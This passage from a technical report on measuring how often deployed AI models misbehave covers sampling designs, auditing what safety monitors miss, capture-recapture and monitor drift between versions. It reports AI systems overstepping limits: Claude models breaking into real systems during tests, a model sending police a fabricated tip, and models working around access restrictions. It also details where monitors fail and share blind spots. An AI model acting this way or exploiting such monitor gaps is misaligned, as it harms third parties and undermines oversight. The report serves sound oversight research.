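| 1 | 0.54 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 800 |
| 4 | 1.57 | About 100 |

At an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was wider than when sampling ignored the score. A few low-scoring violations with very large weights dominated the result. If scores were accurate probabilities, the square-root rule would favor an exponent of 0.5. In this simulation, risk rises much faster than the score, so some larger exponents did better. Pinterest advises using the smallest exponent that yields enough violations.

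The simulations also covered a score that gets worse over time. When the score became much worse at separating violations from other posts, the interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. The effective sample size rose slightly even though the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day per policy area, enough to detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%. Detecting changes that small requires at least about 500 violating posts in each day's sample, by the usual formula for counts. The million conversations in the running example include only 200 bad ones, so a developer with that much traffic a day couldn't match this even by labeling every conversation.

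### Designs that learn as they go

An adaptive design uses the first labels to decide which conversations people should read next. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) describes a method that starts from the classifier's scores, draws a small batch to label, updates its estimate of how likely each item is to be positive, and adjusts each item's chance of being drawn in the next batch. The method was tested on seven datasets, including one of credit card payments with 580 legitimate transactions for every fraud. After 2,000 labels, it gave the most accurate estimate of the F1 score, or tied for it, on all but one dataset. When the classifier's scores were accurate, it had little advantage over sampling with fixed probabilities based on those scores.

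Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, prefer a fixed design that combines bands with score-based odds inside each band, because many companies send items out for labeling in one batch and can't adapt the sample as labels come back. On an Amazon dataset where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones, compared with 2,100 for score-based odds alone and 1,300 for bands alone. With 2,500 labels, the combination no longer beat score-based odds alone. On a small breast cancer dataset, score-based odds alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the score predicted the classifier's errors poorly.

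Varying the sampling rate between groups of items helps less when the outcome is common. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that it saves at most 12.9% of human reviews, even when the language model predicts human ratings very well in one group and poorly in the other.

Gao and colleagues address a different risk. If people check the results as they come in and stop when the interval looks narrow enough, an ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee. For rare misbehavior the effect would be severe, because a sample with no missed cases has a deceptively narrow interval, so the reviewers would usually stop early and report about 16 per 100,000. Gao and colleagues construct a sequence of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so people can safely stop at any point. On votes from Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach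 an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative. The method begins to adapt once it has 30 labels from uniform sampling, but in the running example those 30 would almost certainly all be clean, so it would have nothing to learn from yet.

OpenAI's method, LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively"), combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluation. The classifiers are simple models that compute a probability from a text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The word "recursively" suggests that each round of results guides the next search. A search like this can find examples of misbehavior very efficiently, but to estimate a rate from them, the developer must also record each conversation's chance of being selected.

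#### Measuring sensitivity after deployment

Yahoo Mail used oversampling to check classifiers that sort email into categories such as travel or invoices. In *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) wanted to estimate both precision and sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. For one classifier, 5,000 random emails gave margins of 5.3 and 6.2 points. Using their formula for the best ratio of flagged to passed emails, they met both targets with 265 flagged and 4,340 passed. The margin for sensitivity narrowed mostly because the calculation used the known flag rate of all mail, while the extra flagged emails mainly narrowed the margin for precision.

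When misbehavior is as rare as in the running example, the same formula implies that people would have to label about a million passed conversations, nearly all of them, to estimate the monitor's sensitivity to within 5 points. Random sampling would take about 1.2 million labels, so even the best ratio saves less than a fifth. The monitor's verdict alone can't reduce the labeling much, because every missed case is among the conversations it passed.

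### From a target width to a number of labels

A developer can work backwards from the precision it wants:

1. Choose the half-width h of the 95% interval, in the same units as the rate.
2. Run the monitor on all traffic to get each band's share W, and guess the share y of bad conversations in each band from a pilot or an earlier period.
3. Calculate the total number of labels, (1.96/h)² × (sum over bands of W·√(y(1 − y)))².
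4. Divide the labels among the bands by Neyman's rule.
5. Multiply each band's labels by y to see how many bad conversations to expect there. If the answer is below about five, add labels or report only an upper limit for that band.

Suppose the developer wants to estimate the running example's rate to within 10 per 100,000. Using step 3, this takes about 17,400 labels (1,030 for flagged conversations and 16,300 for passed ones), compared with 77,000 under simple random sampling. But by the calculation in step 5, the labeled passed conversations would include only 0.65 missed cases on average, and none about half the time. To expect five missed cases, the developer would need to label 125,000 passed conversations. The credit card experiment described earlier, where intervals were fairly reliable with 5.6 frauds per sample, suggests that five is close to the minimum.

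The part of the rate that the monitor catches is easier to estimate. For a margin of 2 per 100,000, people would have to label about 1,540 flagged conversations, more than the 1,160 that exist. But with the finite-population correction, 660 are enough to describe this particular traffic.

Choi and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds without any guesses about the bands or a minimum number of cases. But it would require about 184 million labels for a margin of 10 per 100,000, because it allows for the worst possible mix of good and bad conversations. That precaution is reasonable for a benchmark score but far too pessimistic for rare misbehavior.

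Pinterest starts from the smallest change it wants to detect. As a rule of thumb, it divides the half-width of the daily interval by the rate and multiplies by 0.76 to get the smallest detectable weekly change, as a fraction of the rate. Detecting a 50% weekly change in a rate of 20 per 100,000 would therefore require a daily effective sample of about 45,000. Dobi and colleagues recommend trying the sampling scheme for a few days with and without the score, and comparing the number of violations found, the effective sample size and the actual interval width before choosing a design.

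### Who may read the conversations?

Privacy rules can set a conversation's inclusion probability to zero. Williams and colleagues, for example, excluded ChatGPT users who had not consented. Weighting can't correct for such exclusions, so the resulting rate describes only the users who consented.

If the monitor is still allowed to run on the closed conversations, its flags there limit how far off an estimate of the overall rate could be. Suppose reviewers can't read 30% of the traffic, the readable part has a true rate of 20 per 100,000, and the flag rate is 116 per 100,000 everywhere. If the developer is sure that the monitor catches at least 60% of cases, the upper limit calculated earlier, 193 per 100,000, applies to the closed part. The overall rate is then between 14 and 72 per 100,000, even if the rate in the readable part is known exactly.

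Pinterest shows its labellers the content of a post and data about it but not the user's identity, and it keeps the samples in access-controlled tables for a limited time. Only trained staff review posts, and they do so to validate the language model's labels, which also spares people from reading large amounts of harmful material. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to anonymize because users often mention their names, jobs or illnesses. A language model could label conversations that people are not allowed to read, but the developer would have to assume that the model's error rates are the same on those conversations as on the ones people can read.

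Careful sampling reduces the intrusion, since reading 400 flagged conversations exposes far fewer people than reading 400,000 random ones. It also directs reviewers toward the conversations a monitor flagged, and in the running example about 345 of those 400 would be harmless.

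## How can a lab find out what its monitor misses?

Once reviewers have read the flagged conversations, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the cases the monitor missed. In the running example, reviewers find 160 real cases among the flagged conversations, or 16 per 100,000 conversations overall. The other 40 are among the 998,840 conversations that the monitor passed, about one in every 25,000. If the monitor caught 10% of all misbehavior instead of 80%, reviewers could find the same 160 cases, but the true rate would be 160 per 100,000 instead of 20.

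A lab can estimate how many cases its monitor misses by auditing a random sample of the conversations the monitor passed. This requires no assumptions about what the missed cases look like, but it takes a very large number of labels. Methods that need fewer labels mostly turn up the cases that are easiest to find.

### How much a clean audit proves

Suppose reviewers read 2,000 random passed conversations and find no misbehavior. If a share q of all passed conversations is bad, the chance of drawing m clean ones in a row is (1 − q)ᵐ, which is close to e^(−qm) when q is small. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, that happens when qm = 3, so

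upper limit ≈ 3/m

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 clean labels, the limit is 150 per 100,000, so the monitor could have missed up to about 1,500 cases. The lab can conclude from the audit only that the monitor catches at least a tenth of the misbehavior.

The actual rate among passed conversations is 4 per 100,000. To lower the limit to that level, reviewers would have to read 75,000 conversations and find no missed cases. But a sample of that size contains three missed cases on average and has only a 5% chance of containing none. If reviewers find three, the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 12 per 100,000, or from 8 to 117 missed cases.

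A developer could settle for showing that the monitor catches at least half of the misbehavior. That requires about 18,700 labels with no missed cases among them. Even the running example's monitor, which catches 80% of the misbehavior, would produce such a sample only 47% of the time.

#### Reviewers' mistakes

The rule of three assumes that reviewers are always right. A reviewer who mistakenly labels one clean conversation in 1,000 as misbehavior would report about 75 false cases among the 75,000, along with the 3 real ones. Scaling those 78 reports up to all the traffic the monitor passed gives an estimate of about 1,040 missed cases instead of 40, which makes the monitor's sensitivity appear to be 13%.

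Having a second reviewer reread the 78 conversations takes little work. If that reviewer has the same error rate as the first and errs independently, almost no false cases remain. But people tend to misjudge the same conversations. If the second reviewer repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, seven or eight false cases remain, still more than twice the number of real ones. It helps if the second reviewer also has better evidence, such as the full log of what an agent did.

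Rereading positives doesn't find the cases that the first reviewer overlooked. If reviewers recognize only half of the bad conversations, the upper limit from 2,000 clean labels rises from 150 to 300 per 100,000. People also overlook more when bad conversations are rare, and someone who reads 500 conversations a day that the monitor passed would see a real case about once every 50 working days. Developers can slip known bad conversations into the reviewers' queue to measure how many the reviewers recognize and to keep them alert. They have to remove these conversations before calculating the rate.

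### Planted cases

A developer can test the monitor the same way. If it runs 100 known bad conversations through the monitor and 80 are flagged, the monitor's estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 87%. Dividing the 160 confirmed cases by the ends of that interval gives a total between 183 and 226. That looks much better than the result of the 75,000-label audit, and it takes only 100 conversations.

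Planted cases are excellent for finding parts of a monitoring system that are broken or disconnected. The food-ordering agent described earlier, whose gate nobody had connected to the judge that scored its conversations, would have failed such a test at once. The rule of three applies here too, so if a monitor flags all 60 planted cases, its miss rate on cases of that kind is probably below 5%.

A lab can test its monitor on known examples of misbehavior, but the measured miss rate applies only to misbehavior of the kind tested. The lab can replay misbehavior from past traffic, but those cases were caught once already, so they are probably easier than average to catch. Tests that tempt a model into misbehaving show the model's own behavior, though in artificial settings. Conversations written by people or language models can cover misbehavior that nobody has seen yet, but they may not resemble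 anything the monitored model would do.

In the earlier example, the monitor catches 95% of blatant cases and 65% of subtle ones, and half of the real cases are subtle. If only a tenth of the planted cases are subtle, the lab will measure a sensitivity of 92% instead of 80% and estimate 14 missed cases instead of 40. Planting more cases from the same source would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting this error.

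### Does sensitivity carry over from tests to real misbehavior?

A benchmark of harmful requests can give a misleading sensitivity even if every request in it is realistic, because it may include requests the model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, points out that it doesn't matter much whether the monitor catches these. Refused requests don't count as misbehavior when estimating how often a model misbehaves.

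Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, prepared three wordings of each with the same intent, and gave them to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts. Seven monitors then judged the requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. These are the shares they caught in the wording that the model answered most often (340 of the 647):

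| Monitor | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

The probes and Latent Guard read the target model's internal activations, and the other four read the text of the request.

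Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of all 647 requests in this wording but only 26% of the answered ones. A developer who divided the monitor's confirmed catches by 0.40 would underestimate the number of harmful answers by 35%. In another wording, the same monitor flagged 99% of the requests, and a developer who relied on that figure would find only about a quarter of the harmful answers. The usual benchmark score, AUROC, did little to reveal this problem, since it was above 0.85 for most of the monitors.

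None of the four text monitors was given the model's reply. A monitor that has the whole conversation can check whether the model complied, so the gap may well be smaller for the monitors that developers run on finished conversations. Further training also raised Qwen3Guard's sensitivity on answered requests from 24% to 89%, but a developer would still have to measure sensitivity on those requests to know that it had improved.

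Monitors also raise alarms when the model behaves well. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents and ran 17 monitor configurations over them. They made three copies of each of the 548 transcripts in which the agent does something harmful. Each copy matches the original up to some point and then ends in a refusal. When the agent refused at its first opportunity to do harm, monitors instructed to judge its actions still flagged 28–48% of the refusals on most of the models tested, although the researchers had allowed a false-positive rate of 10%.

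If the running example's traffic included 1,000 refusals like these, the monitor would flag 280 to 480 of them, more than its 160 real catches. A reviewer who sees a harmful request and a flag may count the refusal as a real catch, which inflates both the number of cases and the monitor's apparent sensitivity. The exact percentages may not hold in real traffic, because a single Gemma model wrote all the agents' turns and simulated the tools.

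The benchmark also shows that a monitor's score on one kind of misbehavior can be a poor predictor of its score on another. One monitor that read the full conversation had an AUROC of 0.96 when the harmful task came from the user, but 0.52, barely better than guessing, when it came from an instruction planted in a tool's output. When instructed to judge the agent's actions instead, the monitor scored 0.95 on user tasks and 0.99 on planted instructions. A developer who had tested only harmful tasks from the user would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

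A monitor may flag a harmful transcript for something other than the harm. On the user-driven tasks, the action-judging version flagged 94% of the harmful transcripts, but its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in at most 43%. Most of the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. A test that counts any flag in a harmful transcript as a catch includes these early flags. Sensitivity could be lower in real traffic, where the same misbehavior may follow less suspicious steps.

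### Reading just below the threshold

If the monitor gives scores, reviewers can start with the passed conversations that came closest to being flagged. Suppose the top 1% of passed conversations by score, about 10,000, contain 20 of the 40 missed cases. That is one case per 500 conversations, so reviewers would find five on average by labeling 2,500 of them. A random audit of all passed conversations would need 125,000 labels to find as many.

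This gives the developer a good estimate of the missed cases in that 1%, and a lower bound of about 18 per 100,000 on the true rate. The other 20 cases are among the 989,000 conversations with low scores, a rate of 2 per 100,000. To bring the rule-of-three upper limit down to that rate, reviewers would have to label 150,000 of these conversations and find no misbehavior. A stratified estimate can combine the two groups, but only if reviewers also read a random sample of the low-scoring conversations.

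Such an audit finds more if missed cases tend to score just below the threshold, but Karne's data suggest that many do not. The study singled out 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. When Karne loosened the text monitors' thresholds until they flagged 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, the monitors still failed to flag more than a third of these requests. In the running example, the equivalent audit would cover roughly 100,000 conversations and still miss cases like these.

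### A second, stronger monitor

A developer can also run a slower, more capable model over the conversations that the first monitor passed. Suppose this second monitor catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags one clean conversation in 10,000. If its misses are independent of the first monitor's, it will find about 36 of the 40 missed cases and add about 100 false alarms, leaving reviewers about 136 conversations to read.

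But the first monitor missed these 40 cases, so they may be hard for a second monitor to detect too. If the second monitor catches only 10 of them, the confirmed total is 170 and the first monitor appears to have a sensitivity of 94%. The short list of new cases would lead the developer to conclude, wrongly, that few remained.

In Karne's tests, 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests and flagged 1% of harmless prompts. The best pair missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. With its threshold set to allow that many false alarms, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so the second monitor accounted for just 8 of the pair's 45 additional catches.

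A second monitor with access to different evidence, such as the files an agent actually changed, might share fewer blind spots with the first. That isn't certain, because Karne's seven monitors shared blind spots even though some read text and others read activations.

### User reports and capture-recapture

Users sometimes complain about what a model did, and these reports reach the developer without passing through the monitor. There are far too few of them to count misbehavior directly, but the overlap between the reports and the monitor's flags can indicate how much misbehavior both have missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

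Suppose reviewers have confirmed 160 cases that the monitor flagged and 30 that users reported, with 24 cases on both lists. The monitor caught 24 of the 30 reported cases, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all the others, the total is 160/0.80 = 200. In general,

total ≈ (cases from the monitor × cases from reports) ÷ cases on both lists

The two lists contain 166 different cases, so the formula's estimate includes 34 that nobody has seen. The estimate is based on only 30 reports. A 95% interval for 24 out of 30 runs from 61% to 92%, which puts the total between 173 and 260.

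The larger problem is that the lists may not be independent. The formula uses the monitor's sensitivity on reported cases as a stand-in for its sensitivity on all cases. Here is what happens if the true total is 200 and the two sensitivities differ:

| Monitor's sensitivity on reported cases | Expected overlap | Estimated total | Estimated missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28.5 | 168 | 8 |
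| 80% | 24 | 200 | 40 |
| 60% | 18 | 267 | 107 |

The first row is more likely when users mainly report glaring misbehavior, which is also the easiest kind for a monitor to find. The last row could arise if users notice problems that a transcript doesn't show, such as a missing file that the model claimed to have saved. Clerical errors also affect the estimate, which rises from 200 to 240 if the developer fails to match four of the 24 shared cases to their conversations.

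Karne's figures let us test the method on a known number of cases. Of the 344 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 191 and WildGuard caught 167. Every pair of monitors missed at least 108 of the same requests, so these two caught at most 236 between them and must have both caught at least 122. The formula then gives a total of at most 191 × 167/122, or about 261, which is at least 24% too low. The error comes entirely from overlapping misses.

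Capture-recapture estimates exclude cases that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as deception that users never notice and the monitor can't recognize. A third source of cases lets an analyst estimate the dependence between each pair of sources, but the estimated total still excludes cases that none of the three can detect.

### Searching back through old transcripts

Developers can also search their stored transcripts for misbehavior that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic did this in 2026 and found that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

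Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30. An AI agent had picked out the relevant transcripts but overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed this in August because they were gathering material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. They found a fourth incident, from January, in the overlooked set, so the first search had missed one of the four known incidents.

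Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

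Labs can also test newer monitors on past incidents. Anthropic says its classifiers for blocking dangerous autonomous actions would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Its new offline monitors, which read the model's chain of thought, would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most concerning. Stopping two of three incidents is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 9% to 99%, so these tests are more useful for finding weaknesses than for correcting an estimated rate of misbehavior.

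#### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The tip came from a test in which the model had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and others, including some in which models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

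Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs rather than through a complaint. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that this happened on September 28, 72 days after the model sent the tip. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If any monitor flagged the tip in July, nobody acted on the flag.

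In the meantime, Anthropic had been searching its transcripts for other things. In August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company ran monitors over recent tests of unreleased models, looking for escapes from closed test environments and for configuration errors. That left out the test of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale and was meant to use the open web during the test. The search of 481 million transcripts reported only incidents about as severe as the break-ins, and Anthropic considers the later cases much less severe. A search that finds nothing more therefore puts an upper limit only on the rate of the behavior it was looking for.

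The model may not have broken a rule, because its instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Even a very sensitive monitor might have passed the tip if it checked the model's actions against those instructions. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). By the rule of three, about 60 varied test cases without a miss would support a claim of at least 95% sensitivity, provided that the cases resemble what models will do next.

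### When misbehavior depends on intent

Some misbehavior is an action that anyone can check, such as deleting a file without permission. Deception and sabotage also depend on what the model knew or was trying to do. If a coding agent reports that all tests passed when two failed, it may have lied or it may have misread the output, and the transcript can look the same either way. Adding reviewers won't settle which happened if there is no evidence to distinguish the two.

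Uncertainty about intent affects missed cases more than flagged ones. A monitor tends to flag a transcript in which the model writes out a plan to deceive, and reviewers can confirm the intent from the same passage. Without such a passage, the monitor is more likely to pass the transcript, and reviewers auditing passed traffic are less likely to agree on whether it shows intentional misbehavior. Planted test cases have the same problem. Removing the signs of intent to make a case harder may leave a transcript that no longer shows intentional misbehavior, so it's unclear whether a monitor that passes it has made a mistake.

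Even specialists with complete transcripts can change their minds. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude's chain of thought kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and studied their internal activations. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased toward believing it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this, and that Anthropic should not have judged Claude's beliefs only by what Claude said. This analysis took weeks for a handful of runs, and no developer could repeat it for every doubtful conversation in an audit.

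A developer can define the behavior by what reviewers can observe, for instance by counting every false report of test results, whether or not it was intentional. The rate is then measurable, but it includes honest mistakes. A developer that wants to keep intent in the definition can count the undecided cases separately. If reviewers judge the behavior clearly intentional in 120 flagged conversations out of a million and can't decide about another 80, the rate based on flags alone is between 120 and 200 per million. Missed cases would add to that, and a larger share of them would probably be undecidable.

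## How can a drifting monitor be told from a changing model?

Suppose the running example's monitor flagged 116 conversations per 100,000 last month and flags 136 this month. The model may be misbehaving more. But users may also have brought different tasks, the developer may have changed the monitor or widened its policy, or a new model may write more harmless replies that look like misbehavior. If only the false-positive rate f has risen, from 0.0010 to 0.0012, the true rate is still 20 per 100,000, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with last month's error rates gives 45, as calculated earlier.

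Two checks narrow down the cause. Reviewers can read a sample of this month's flags, and the developer can run the current monitor again over last month's stored conversations. This is what each check would show, per million conversations, if only one thing had changed:

| Cause of the rise | Real cases among this month's 1,360 flags | Flags when the monitor re-reads last month's conversations |
|---|---|---|
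| Misbehavior rises from 20 to 45 per 100,000 | 360 | 1,160 |
| Role-play grows from 5% to 7% of traffic | 160 | 1,160 |
| A new monitor version has an f of 0.0012 | 160 | 1,360 |
| A new model writes more suspicious-looking but harmless replies | 160 | 1,160 |
| A wider policy, with a matching monitor prompt, covers another 25 cases per 100,000 | 360 | 1,360 |

A sample of 200 flags would contain about 53 real cases in the first and last rows and about 24 in the others, a difference that sampling error would rarely obscure. Rerunning the monitor on old conversations requires no human labels, because the conversations haven't changed, so any change in the count must come from the monitor.

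A change in traffic and a change of model give the same result on both checks. The developer can separate them by having the old and new models answer the same prompts, as Williams and colleagues do in their simulations. Several causes often act at once, which may be why OpenAI's rates moved so much within single deployments.

### How much do monitors change between versions?

Many monitors run on commercial language models, which their providers replace within months. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), an audit of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, reports that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. With the same prompt and the same 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5.5. Between two Gemini versions, it fell by 53 points on 60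 submissions. Running the same version twice on about two dozen papers changed the verdict on at most five.

Careful prompting didn't remove the gap. When Guo told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the older one still accepted 92% and the newer one 12%. Replacing the standing instructions in the software that ran the models with a single line cut the older version's acceptance rate from 82% to 57% but changed none of the newer version's ratings. A developer that tests a prompt change on one version can't assume it will have the same effect on the next.

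A newer version of a model can be a stricter or more lenient judge than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a test set of 48 proposals, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written comments differed between proposals. As a monitor, it would flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the threshold.

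A shift of 0.45 standard deviations in a monitor's suspicion scores could ruin an estimate of rare misbehavior. Suppose the scores for clean conversations follow a bell curve, and the threshold flags one in 1,000 of them. If every score rises by 0.45 standard deviations, about four in 1,000 clean conversations cross the threshold. Correcting with the old false-positive rate f would then give an estimate of about 410 cases per 100,000 instead of 20.

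Some upgrades change a model's accuracy very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on tasks with known answers. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between releases, and none of the nine tests found a significant difference. This is reassuring for comparing chatbots but offers little reassurance in the running example, where a change of 0.02 percentage points in f is enough to turn 20 into 45.

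The monitor may change even when its version number doesn't. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as the judge. An effect that was strong in eight runs in May 2026 was absent from eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update. This is only one case, but a developer checking only version numbers would have missed the change.

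### Re-scoring a fixed set of items

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to catch such changes while monitoring continues. The setting is a company that uses a language-model judge to watch the quality of its product, and wants to know whether a falling score means a worse product or a changed judge. The method works like this:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, the anchors. The judge scores them too, and the average difference between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline.
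2. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few ordinary items.
3. A statistical test compares the new differences with the baseline.
4. A separate test watches the scores of ordinary items for a drop in quality.
5. If the anchor test raises an alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the quality test does, the company waits for a set number of further items, the guard window, and blames the product if the anchors stay quiet.

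The anchors and their labels never change, so a worse product can't affect them. Only a different judge can.

The test in step 3 has to allow for people checking it continuously. It works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. Scores and labels both lie between 0 and 1, and the test rescales each difference to the same range:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1)/2

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. If the bet is that the judge has become harsher, each re-scored anchor multiplies the wealth by

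1 + λ·(g₀ − g)

where g₀ is the baseline and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only and capped so that the wealth never becomes negative. With a λ of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.5, a g of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a g of 0.6 multiplies it by 0.95. While the judge stays the same, the average multiplier is exactly 1. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the monitoring lasts. Li's main experiment has five scoring criteria and bets in both directions on each. With ten bets and an alarm at 100, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

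#### Li's experiments

Li ran the method on human-rated chatbot answers and on human-rated summaries. Each run contained 1,200 items, and the change came after item 300. The main configuration had 200 anchors, and the judge re-scored one after every five items.

One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchor test detected it in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, with a median delay of 498 items, or about 100 re-scored anchors. On summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs, with a median delay of 555 items. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

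The harder test kept the same judge model but gave it a stricter prompt, which made the product look worse. Median delays were shorter (370 items on chatbot answers and 205 on summaries) because the scores moved further. On chatbot answers, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items, and in 10 of 120 with a window of 300. On summaries, the wider window removed all such errors. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, but the method still reports only that the judge changed. Li accepts this because scores from a changed judge are not evidence about the product, but the company must then recheck the product after recalibrating the judge.

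Li also tried what the paper describes as standard industry practice, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated after each new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers in which nothing had changed, compared with about 3% for Li's own test.

#### Anchors for a rare behavior

Li's judge scores quality on a scale, so every anchor gives some information about a shift. But a monitor that flags one clean conversation in 1,000 would flag, on average, only 0.2 anchors in a set of 200 clean ones, so a one-fifth rise in f would go unnoticed, as it would in the small audits described earlier.

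A developer can compare monitor versions on many more items by replaying stored traffic without human labels. Suppose the old monitor flagged 116 of 100,000 stored conversations and the new one flags 136 of the same conversations, adding 26 flags and dropping 6. Only the 32 changed verdicts matter, and a split of 26 to 6 is very unlikely to be chance. Comparing 116 flags in one sample of traffic with 136 in a different sample would be inconclusive, because counts of that size often differ by 20 by chance. Language models don't always repeat their verdicts, so the developer should also run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change without an update.

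### What anchors can't show

An anchor test that detects no change rules out a large change in the monitor but none of the other causes. If role-play grows from 5% to 7% of traffic, the monitor's f rises to 0.0012 even though its verdict on every stored conversation stays the same. Li's method would attribute this to the product, which in that paper covers any change in the incoming items as well as in their quality. A developer that publishes a rate of misbehavior needs to tell those two kinds of change apart.

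The correction is easy when the developer can recognize the kind of traffic that has grown. In the earlier example, f is 1,050 per 100,000 for role-play and 50 for everything else. Weighting these by the new traffic shares gives an f of 120 per 100,000, and the corrected rate returns to 20. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes an alarm for unanticipated changes in traffic. It detected 87% of 800 simulated shifts without also raising an alarm on matching unshifted traffic, and its false-alarm rate was between 2% and 10%, depending on the classifier. Such an alarm is a reason to label again, but it doesn't measure the new error rates.

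Anchors can also overstate or understate a change in the monitor. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Gemma model was stricter than its predecessor by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on a larger pool of proposals. For GPT-5.5, the anchors understated the change, at 0.45 compared with 0.73 on the pool. The new Gemma model was also harsher on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones, which the average concealed. A monitor could likewise become stricter about fiction and more lenient about code while its overall flag rate on the anchors stayed constant.

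### Reusing error rates for a new model

The release of a new model is when people most want to compare rates, and also when old error rates are least reliable. Fiedler works out what happens when someone measures a judge's errors on one model and uses them to correct the results for another. In this report's notation, the error in the corrected rate is

bias = [ (1 − θ)·Δf + θ·ΔSe ]/J

where Δf and ΔSe are the differences in the judge's error rates between the new model and the old one, and J belongs to the old one. The J in the denominator means that a weak judge magnifies any mismatch. In the running example, a Δf of 0.0002 gives a bias of 25 per 100,000, which is the gap between 20 and 45.

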